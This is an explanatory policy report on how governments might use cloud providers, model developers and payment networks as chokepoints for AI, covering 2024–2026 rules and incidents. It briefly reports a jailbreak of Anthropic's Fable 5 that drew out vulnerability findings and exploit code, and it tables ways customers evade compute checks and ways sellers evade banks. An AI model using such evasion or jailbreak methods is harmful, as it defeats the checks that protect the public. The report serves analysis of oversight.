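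Classification errors matter because illegal projects are rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 large workloads, of which 20 are unlicensed training runs. A classifier that catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 2% of everything else would produce 19 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. The provider could reasonably phone every flagged customer to ask what they were doing, but it could not reasonably disconnect them all.

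A cloud provider can't determine some facts without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues give as examples which data a developer used for training and whether it ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing", which prevents the provider from seeing a customer's work, will eventually help. It could let the customer prove a specific fact about the work without revealing the rest, such as that it ran a safety test, though someone would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

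The importer's cloud provider has even less information, because an agent puts much the same load on a server whether it pays a fraudster or a genuine supplier. The provider can stop the agent quickly, but only after the importer or her bank tells it which account to close.

### The 2024 proposal and its privacy critics

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud services. American providers and the foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify foreign customers' identities by collecting details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used enough compute to build the most advanced models, since a dangerous model could just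 as well come from an American company.

Privacy advocates objected that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. A dissident who rents a small server for a website would have to identify herself, and anyone who hacked the provider's records could find her. Foreign customers might also leave for providers in other countries. These objections are strong against a rule that covers every small website, but much weaker for a company that rents thousands of chips, which rarely has a good reason to stay anonymous. Heim and colleagues would limit their scheme to customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars.

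The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have gone no further. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order, so the revocation left part of their legal basis in place.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026), as new data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. BIS (2026) returned to the problem in mid-November, when it announced an interim final rule meant to stop companies from getting round the export controls on chips this way. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January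 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips or servers if it knows they will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

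Suppose a data centre in Osaka wants to buy 500 more H100s. It already rents 800 to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese games company. At 15,832 TPP each, those 800 chips provide about 12.7 million TPP, so the seller needs a licence for the new sale. If the subsidiary rented only 700 chips, the total would be 11.1 million TPP, which is below the licensing threshold.

The Osaka company might move 400 of the chips to a second site in Nagoya. If the two sites shared workloads, the chips would still count together, because the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that operators can't evade the rule by splitting capacity. Unlinked sites count separately. It is less clear whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each would count together. Morrison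 Foerster describes the threshold as applying to compute for covered "companies", while Katten describes it as applying to compute for a single company.

If a Korean company acted as an intermediary and rented the 800 chips to train a model for the Chinese company, or to supply it with one, the seller would still need a licence, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Hardware data can't show who will eventually use a model, so the data centre would have to rely on contracts and on what the Korean company told it.

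#### Supplier checks and ownership

Chip sellers must obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers, and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. This design is sensible because a seller gains nothing by failing to ask, whereas the early court rulings on CompuServe and Prodigy made it safer for a gatekeeper not to look.

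The ownership test is harder to apply. The licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the checks must also cover direct and indirect ownership or control, partly to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes customers under Chinese ownership or control as covered. A Singaporean start-up, for example, might have no parent company but a minority Chinese investor who can appoint most of its board. A cautious data centre operator would treat the start-up as Chinese, but a less cautious one could cite a law firm's summary for the opposite view. Company registers also often don't record that kind of control.

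#### Chips already in use

The rule still applies after a sale. If the Osaka data centre bought its chips to serve Japanese customers and later rented 800 to the Chinese subsidiary, BIS would treat the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip had moved. The operator would have to apply for the licence, and Jones Day notes that suppliers must warn buyers of this requirement.

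Data centres that already provided computing power above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". An operator that plans to buy newer chips every few years has good reason to take that threat seriously, but one that has all the chips it needs may not. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would exempt operators from.

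BIS exempted compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. A Chinese shopping app could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP to recommend products, but it would lose the exemption if the same system also wrote product descriptions. Katten found a contradiction, since the rule's introduction gives operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence. The exemption also means that the provider must again know what its customer's software does.

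A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports, but they are not exempt from the 12 million TPP threshold.

According to the National Law Review, the new rule does not cover chips in American data centres because they have not been exported. A Chinese company that can't rent 800 chips in Osaka may therefore be able to rent them in Virginia.

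### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold is equivalent to 12,000,000 / 15,832, or about 758 H100s. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers, according to the National Law Review's calculations:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
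| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

For an H100, dividing TPP by 16 gives the speed on 16-bit numbers, so H100s at the threshold can together perform 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. The same division would overstate the 16-bit speed of a B300, whose TPP comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. Assume that a customer runs H100s exactly at the threshold for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), trains on 16-bit numbers and achieves 40% of the peak speed:

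C = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. This customer could do about a ninth of that work in 90 days and would need a little over two years to do all of it. Training on 8-bit numbers could halve the time, and running the chips at a lower share of their peak speed would lengthen it.

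The rule limits the computing power a customer can use at any one time, but not the total over a year. A customer could keep 750 chips running indefinitely, and better algorithms would let it do more with them each year.

In another way, the threshold is quite low. Renting 750 H100s for 90 days would cost about $3.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, far less than the cost of the workloads Heim and colleagues had in mind. The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a licence. BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and has now formally rescinded it. The new threshold will affect medium-sized companies as well as the largest developers, so data centres will have many more customers to check.

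### Is renting out a chip an export?

BIS had long held that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as WilmerHale quotes BIS (2009). According to Legal 500, BIS (2014) reaffirmed that opinion when a company asked about software that customers used in the cloud without downloading it.

Members of Congress seemed to agree that BIS needed a new law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate's version, as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when companies train models on American chips remotely. BIS had supported the bill, which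 has not become law. A data centre that challenged the new rule could fairly argue that BIS would not have sought this power if it already had it.

BIS can reply that the rule mostly controls goods. Governments have long made sales conditional on how the buyer will use the product, and a seller who ships 500 chips to Osaka is clearly exporting something. This argument works well for new sales, but it is much weaker when the Osaka data centre signs a new customer to use chips it has owned for years, because the customer receives only the service that BIS said in 2009 it did not regulate.

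BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always included cases where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. So if a data centre with 600 H100s rented 400 to a Chinese company, it would be well below the new threshold, but the arrangement could have been illegal since 2023. BIS encourages such companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and few companies will want to report arrangements that official guidance had appeared to allow.

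A rule can change behaviour even if its legal basis is uncertain. A data centre that depends on American chips may turn Chinese customers away rather than spend years in court. BIS would then get most of what it wanted without a judge deciding whether it had the power to impose the rule.

### When providers have cut customers off

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice. Parler went offline, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to take it back. The site returned about a month later, once it had found another host. The cut-off worked quickly, but it was temporary and also disconnected users who had not posted threats.

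Microsoft acted more slowly and more selectively in 2025. In August the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. About seven weeks later, in September, Microsoft said it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, but it left other services to the Israeli military running. The company said its review had relied on its own business records, not the customer's content, which supports Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can learn a good deal without reading private data. But it began the review only after journalists had told it what to look for. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the original story.

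That July, by contrast, Microsoft suspended email and other online services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, within days of new European Union sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for the services and that European sanctions did not bind it in India. Microsoft restored them about a week later. Microsoft could act quickly because Nayara was named on a published list, so nobody had to investigate. The suspension affected ordinary office work at the refinery because Microsoft had withdrawn whole services.

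Providers can evidently disconnect a customer within days when someone else has already identified it. Establishing what a customer is doing takes longer, and a customer who sees the investigation coming can use that time to leave. Speed matters more than proof for the importer's agent, so a provider could suspend the agent's account as soon as the importer asked and investigate later, if it had recorded in advance that she was entitled to ask.

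### How customers get round the checks

Each way of avoiding a provider's checks tends to leave some sign, although an honest customer can leave the same one.

| Method | How it works | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers | A reseller rents chips in bulk and lets them out to customers the provider never meets | The reseller won't name its customers or accept audits |
| Shell customers | A new company signs the contract on behalf of a hidden user | A large order from a firm with no products or engineers, paid for by somebody else |
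| Split workloads | Several accounts each stay below the threshold | Accounts share payment details or software, and start and stop together |
| Providers abroad | The customer moves to a provider that the rule does not reach | A large customer leaves soon after new checks begin |
| Private data centres | A developer runs its own chips and has no outside provider | Large chip purchases and power connections, but little rented capacity |

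Katten names opaque resellers and brokers as a risk under the new American rule. It advises data centres to prohibit resale to restricted customers and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate. Those terms give a provider grounds to act, but a provider that depends on one reseller for a third of its income will be tempted to accept vague answers instead of using them.

A Chinese company could split its order, renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres for a total of 7,000, without any of them crossing the threshold. To train one large model, it would have to connect the sites, which could make them "linked" under the rule and would create traffic that somebody could notice. It could run a finished model for its customers without connecting the sites, because each could hold its own copies. The rule therefore restricts large training runs much more than large-scale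 use. No single provider would see all ten contracts, so only a regulator that collected records from every provider could add them up.

Heim and colleagues regard adoption by many countries as essential, since developers could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest. The United States is using pressure to try to achieve some of this. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Such threats work only on countries that want American chips. A data centre that uses Huawei's chips to serve Chinese customers has little to lose, and it will attract more business as American chips become harder to rent.

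Developers that own their data centres are the most serious exception, because they include some of the companies that train the largest models. Google and Meta can't credibly act as independent gatekeepers for their own researchers. Applying the same duties to internal use would at least create records for an inspector to read. But if the inspector found an illegal training run, no outside provider could switch it off. The regulator would have to order the company to stop and, if it refused, try to restrict its supply of chips or electricity.

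## Access to models

Even a developer with no outside cloud provider can cut off customers of a hosted model, because they never receive a copy of it. Every request they send goes through servers that the developer or a partner runs.

Each request carries a key, a kind of password that identifies the customer's account. The developer can cancel the key, close the account or refuse connections that appear to come from a particular country. It can also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous questions or answers. If it withdraws the model, every customer loses access at once. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

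Users often reach a model through a company other than its developer. The importer probably got her agent from a software company that uses one access key for hundreds of customers. If the model's developer cancelled that key, her payments to the fraudster would stop, but so would every other customer's payments. If the software company attached a customer number to each request, the developer could block only hers.

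Losing access to a model may not stop the agent. The National Law Review (2026) advises companies to check their software's routing and fallback rules, which can send a request to a second model when the first is unavailable. An agent with such rules could lose access to Claude, switch to GPT and keep paying the fraudster, so the importer would still need her bank to freeze the account.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

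In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale. The company had released two versions of it on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend their systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

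Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer that sued over the order. Because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

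The letter did not explain the security concern, and Anthropic disputed the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Officials may have had a reason they did not give. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, citing anonymous sources, mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos.

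On 26 June Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 companies and institutions had access to the model, according to a Reuters source cited in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could list its users by name, which they could not do for a public product.

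Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. It promised government evaluators expanded access to its most advanced models before release. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and that the specific terms of the commitments remain secret.

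Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years when Commerce showed in June that it could take the company's best product off the market in an evening. Other developers have probably noticed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed to this anyway, but Anthropic's loss may have influenced its decision.

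### Speed and precision

The order took effect within hours, whereas BIS began investigating Megaspeed about two years before blacklisting it. The order worked this quickly because Anthropic controlled the servers and obeyed the letter, even though it thought the letter was mistaken. If Anthropic had refused, officials would have needed a court order or help from cloud providers, and either would have taken longer.

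The order was much less precise. An internet address suggests where a customer is, and a payment card suggests where she banks, but neither shows her citizenship. From this data, a French engineer working in Texas would look American to Anthropic, and an American on holiday in Paris might look French. Even checking passports would not have settled every case, because the legal definition of a foreign national excludes lawful residents of the United States.

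To prepare for the next order, it makes more sense for a developer to verify the few customers who want the most dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, than to check every customer's nationality. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, checking everyone would raise the same privacy objections as identity checks on every cloud customer. The public version then needs safeguards good enough for the government to tolerate anonymous users. In June, the government decided that Fable 5's safeguards did not meet that standard.

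### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. It has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use those grounds for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person worldwide.

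Apart from objections to rule by executive order, the main legal dispute is whether someone who sends a prompt and gets a reply has received an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the exporter "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling a chat with Fable a release is a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS's old advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export supports that conclusion.

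Commerce could reply that access can amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Through distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from this kind of export.

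The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory might justify blocking instructions for building a missile part, but it fits the June order poorly because the order covered the models themselves and so also blocked help with recipes.

No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned. In November, according to Holland & Knight, BIS's new rule on remote access removed the Biden administration's listed export control on the weights of advanced models. The government has therefore claimed power over conversations with a model while removing a published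 control on its weights. The weights are the more natural thing to control, since anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

### When developers cut customers off

Developers can also refuse customers without a government order. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The change targeted Chinese companies that used Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. A 50% test is simple to apply, but it misses companies that a minority investor controls.

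Customers can also lie about who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A model's developer therefore has to look for links between accounts, as a cloud provider does with split workloads.

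OpenAI knew who its customer was in its dispute with Cursor, a popular coding tool. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, bought the company behind Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that Musk's companies had violated contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership (Shah and Kalia, 2026).

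OpenAI never carried out its plan to cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended the access on 12 November and reversed its decision on 2 December, under an agreement with stronger protections for its models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own keys, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes.

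The threat may have won OpenAI better terms, but the companies have disclosed so little that outsiders can't tell who benefits from the new protections. OpenAI sells Codex, a rival coding tool, so it had a commercial reason to weaken Cursor whether or not SpaceX was likely to break the rules. A regulator that relied on developers to police their customers would have to watch for cut-offs that mainly hurt competitors.

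### What remains within reach after an open release

People who download a model's weights need no key or account to use the model, and they can retrain it to remove its refusals. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) quotes Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, as saying that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models". Her claim is largely true of copies already downloaded, but governments still have some leverage over the companies that publish, distribute and use open models.

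| Leverage point | What a government could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Testing or approval before the developer publishes the weights | Developers abroad, and thieves who leak weights |
| Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Removal of the weights, or downloads for verified users only | Existing copies, which people can share directly |
| App stores | Removal of apps built on the model | Websites, installed apps and the weights themselves |
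| Commercial users | An end to using the model in their products | Criminals, private individuals and companies abroad |

The first release of a model's weights matters most because refusing access then can prevent copies from existing. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, somebody had leaked the weights online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not retrieve the ones people had already saved.

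Hosting sites can still make a dangerous model harder for casual users to find if their owners want to. Broadband Breakfast mentions that Nvidia was reportedly buying Hugging Face for $13 billion. Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, so it would have a commercial reason to keep popular models available.

App stores have less influence over the model itself. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months in 2025 because of privacy concerns. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could still download DeepSeek's open weights. The suspension was a reasonable way to press DeepSeek on its handling of personal data, but it would have done little to keep the model from a hacker.

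Hardware limits who can run the largest open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so at half a byte each its weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Most people would have to rent a machine like that or use a company that hosts the model, and a government could order either supplier to stop. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up only 4 gigabytes at the same precision and can run on a laptop.

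### How much time a control on hosted models buys

Controls that cover only hosted models stop working once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It also estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. On those figures, such controls would delay open access to a new ability by a few months to a little over a year.

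The lag could be longer for a particular skill. Anthropic claimed at the end of June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. For the behaviour in the Amazon report, however, there may have been no lag. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could already reproduce it, and an order addressed to Anthropic could not switch that model off.

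Access controls may lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. How useful the extra months are depends on what people do with them. If a new model can find flaws in banking software, its developer can give it to banks first, so they can repair the flaws before criminals get an equivalent model. A few months may be enough for a bank that updates its systems every week, but not for a hospital whose scanners run on software that nobody maintains.

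## Payments and merchant access

An agent that loses access to one model can switch to another, but it still needs a way to pay suppliers. Banks already know who holds each account, and they can usually refuse one customer's next payment without affecting anyone else. An importer's bank is therefore more useful for enforcement than a chipmaker or a cloud provider.

### Who can refuse a card payment

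A payment with a Visa or Mastercard card involves at least five parties. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual sequence. The merchant sends the card details and the price to its own bank. That bank uses the card network to ask the buyer's bank for approval, and often gets an answer in real time. Approval only reserves the money. The transfer typically follows about a day later, and the merchant can cancel the sale before then.

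| Party | What it can check | How it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whether she wanted the purchase | Cancels the card, or disputes the charge afterwards |
| Merchant | The buyer's address and signs of fraud | Declines the order |
| Merchant's bank | The merchant's business, history and rate of disputed charges | Closes the merchant's account |
| Card network | Whether its member banks follow its rules | Fines a bank, or ends its right to serve merchants |
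| Buyer's bank | The available funds, the amount, and the merchant's country and type of business | Declines the payment |

Which bank is best placed to enforce a rule depends on who is breaking it. If an AI agent has no person responsible for it, the buyer's bank should refuse the payment, because it issued the card the agent is using. If a website sells an illegal AI service, the merchant's bank can stop card payments from every customer by closing the site's account.

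The merchant's bank has its own reason to be careful, because it must cover disputed charges if the merchant disappears. Banks therefore commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, a shop that sells $2 million of goods a month would have $1.2 million tied up after six months. The bank can take fines and refunds out of that money, and a merchant accused of a crime may lose all of it. This partly solves the problem of judgment-proof companies, since the bank already has the money when somebody discovers the breach.

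A merchant that loses one account may struggle to open another. ICMEC's *Internet Merchant Acquisition* (2016), a guide from a child-protection organisation, describes banks asking new online merchants about their other businesses and whether an earlier bank had dropped them. Payment companies also share a list called MATCH. According to GoDaddy, which sells payment services, a processor adds merchants to the list when it closes their accounts for problems such as fraud or excessive disputes, and other processors use the list to screen applicants. One company's refusal can therefore lead others across the industry to refuse the same merchant. This helps keep out fraudsters, but it can do serious harm to a merchant listed by mistake.

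### Three banks behind most spam

The best evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything a spammer needed to make a sale. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and bought medicines, replica watches and pirated software from the sites behind them. They identified the merchant's bank for 76 of these purchases, which went through only 13 banks.

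"Click Trajectories" found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in its spam feeds. That figure measures advertising rather than sales, so a shop that sent a lot of spam but sold little would still count heavily. It also assumes, reasonably, that all sites in the same sales network used the same bank. The study's test purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

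Spammers could easily replace most of their other supplies. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered web hosting. But a new merchant account required fees, paperwork and a bank willing to take on a risky customer. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that banking was probably the most critical part of the business, but they had not seen anyone try to cut off spammers' access to it.

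Brand owners soon began buying counterfeit goods to identify the merchant's bank. They then complained to the card networks, which could fine the bank if it kept the merchant as a customer. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks over two years, attempting 676 purchases and completing 429. After a complaint, the merchant's account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened when they next tried to buy from the same seller.

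| Accounts that went out of use | Number | Next purchase used the same bank | Next purchase used a different bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint | 141 | 49 | 66 | 26 |
| Pharmacy, complaint | 32 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Overall, 69% of the next purchases from sellers after a complaint went through a different bank. Of the accounts that drew a complaint, 21% had no working successor, compared with 18% of those that drew none. Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but the table shows little evidence that a complaint usually drove a pharmacy out of business.

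Software sellers did much worse. In 6 of the 16 cases where someone had complained (38%), no later purchase succeeded, compared with 18% where nobody had. Sixteen accounts are too few to prove much, and some sellers may have refused purchases only because they recognised the researchers. But sellers' messages to their partners support the same conclusion. One network announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum user soon reported that all the pirated-software networks had closed.

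McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software company pursued every network selling pirated software, and then each new account those networks opened, until even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept them. The pharmacy campaign was less consistent but still hurt sellers. One pharmacy advertiser complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", and a seller that changed banks could forfeit over $1 million in held-back revenue.

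### How sellers kept taking cards

Sellers responded by trying to stop investigators from completing purchases. Some phoned new customers or asked for photo identification, which also drove away real buyers. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were now going through. By 2016, according to McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, crooked payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

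Others misled the banks. Merchants must use a code for their type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy transactions had the right one. After Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies, almost half had the wrong code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries, and that share later approached 70%. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* describes scam shops that still use the same basic trick, hiding the connection between their websites and the accounts that receive the money.

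Two software sellers simply removed the complaining company's products and kept selling everyone else's. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, and the other owners hadn't organised themselves. A law against some AI service could avoid this gap by letting a regulator complain on behalf of any victim. The regulator would also need a budget for repeated test purchases, which cost a few tens of dollars each, far less than the damage a closed account does to the seller.

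### Civitai and deepfake sites

Card companies have already influenced Civitai, a well-known site where people share AI image models, including small add-on models that reproduce a particular person's face. Users had made sexual images of real people with these models. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site because Civitai would not give up AI-generated explicit material. That month Civitai also banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies.

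The models survived the ban. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai kept running and switched to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. Payment pressure seems to have helped change the policy of a company that wanted to stay in business, but it could not retrieve files that people had already downloaded. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the new laws, which would have given Civitai a reason to act even if its payment processor had stayed.

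In an August 2025 letter, 47 American attorneys general asked payment companies to do more to identify sellers of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and to stop processing their payments. The request was not legally binding. The companies appear to have published no count of the accounts they closed in response, so the letter's effect is difficult to judge.

The spam campaign suggests that such a request would be more effective if it identified the accounts receiving the money. Brand owners gave the networks that information for particular purchases, whereas a general letter leaves banks to find the sellers. An attorney general's office could make purchases itself and report which accounts were paid. A statute defining the forbidden service would also help, because a bank that has to guess will tend to drop lawful sites too, and because the same power could be used for political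 ends.

### How AI agents pay

The easiest way to let an agent buy things is to give it a card number. The owner can freeze the card in her banking app, but the bank will then decline her own purchases on it as well as the agent's. Anyone who steals the number from the agent can also use it until she notices.

Visa and Mastercard announced more selective systems in April 2025, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. The agent receives a token that replaces the card number and is tied to that agent. The owner can limit the agent's spending. If she cancels the token, the agent can't make new purchases, but her card still works. Cancellation won't necessarily recover a payment her bank has already approved.

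A spending limit is useful even when nobody notices the fraud for a while. If the token allows at most L dollars a day and the owner takes d days to notice, she can lose no more than

L × d

A limit of $2,000 a day allows at most $6,000 of spending during a three-day delay. A daily limit also works when an agent splits a $12,000 payment in two to stay below an approval threshold, because both halves count towards the limit. However, a genuine $12,000 invoice will need the owner's attention.

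Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, provides a way to prove that an agent has its owner's authority to buy something. The owner uses a cryptographic key to sign a "mandate" that merchants and banks can check. She might approve an exact basket and price, or allow the agent to buy up to 500 boxes for no more than $400 before Friday. The signed mandate makes it easier to settle later disputes over what she authorised. It can't show that the supplier is genuine, so a fraudster could sell the agent 500 nonexistent boxes for $390 and still meet the mandate's terms. AP2 also doesn't move the money, so stopping a payment still depends on the bank or wallet company that does.

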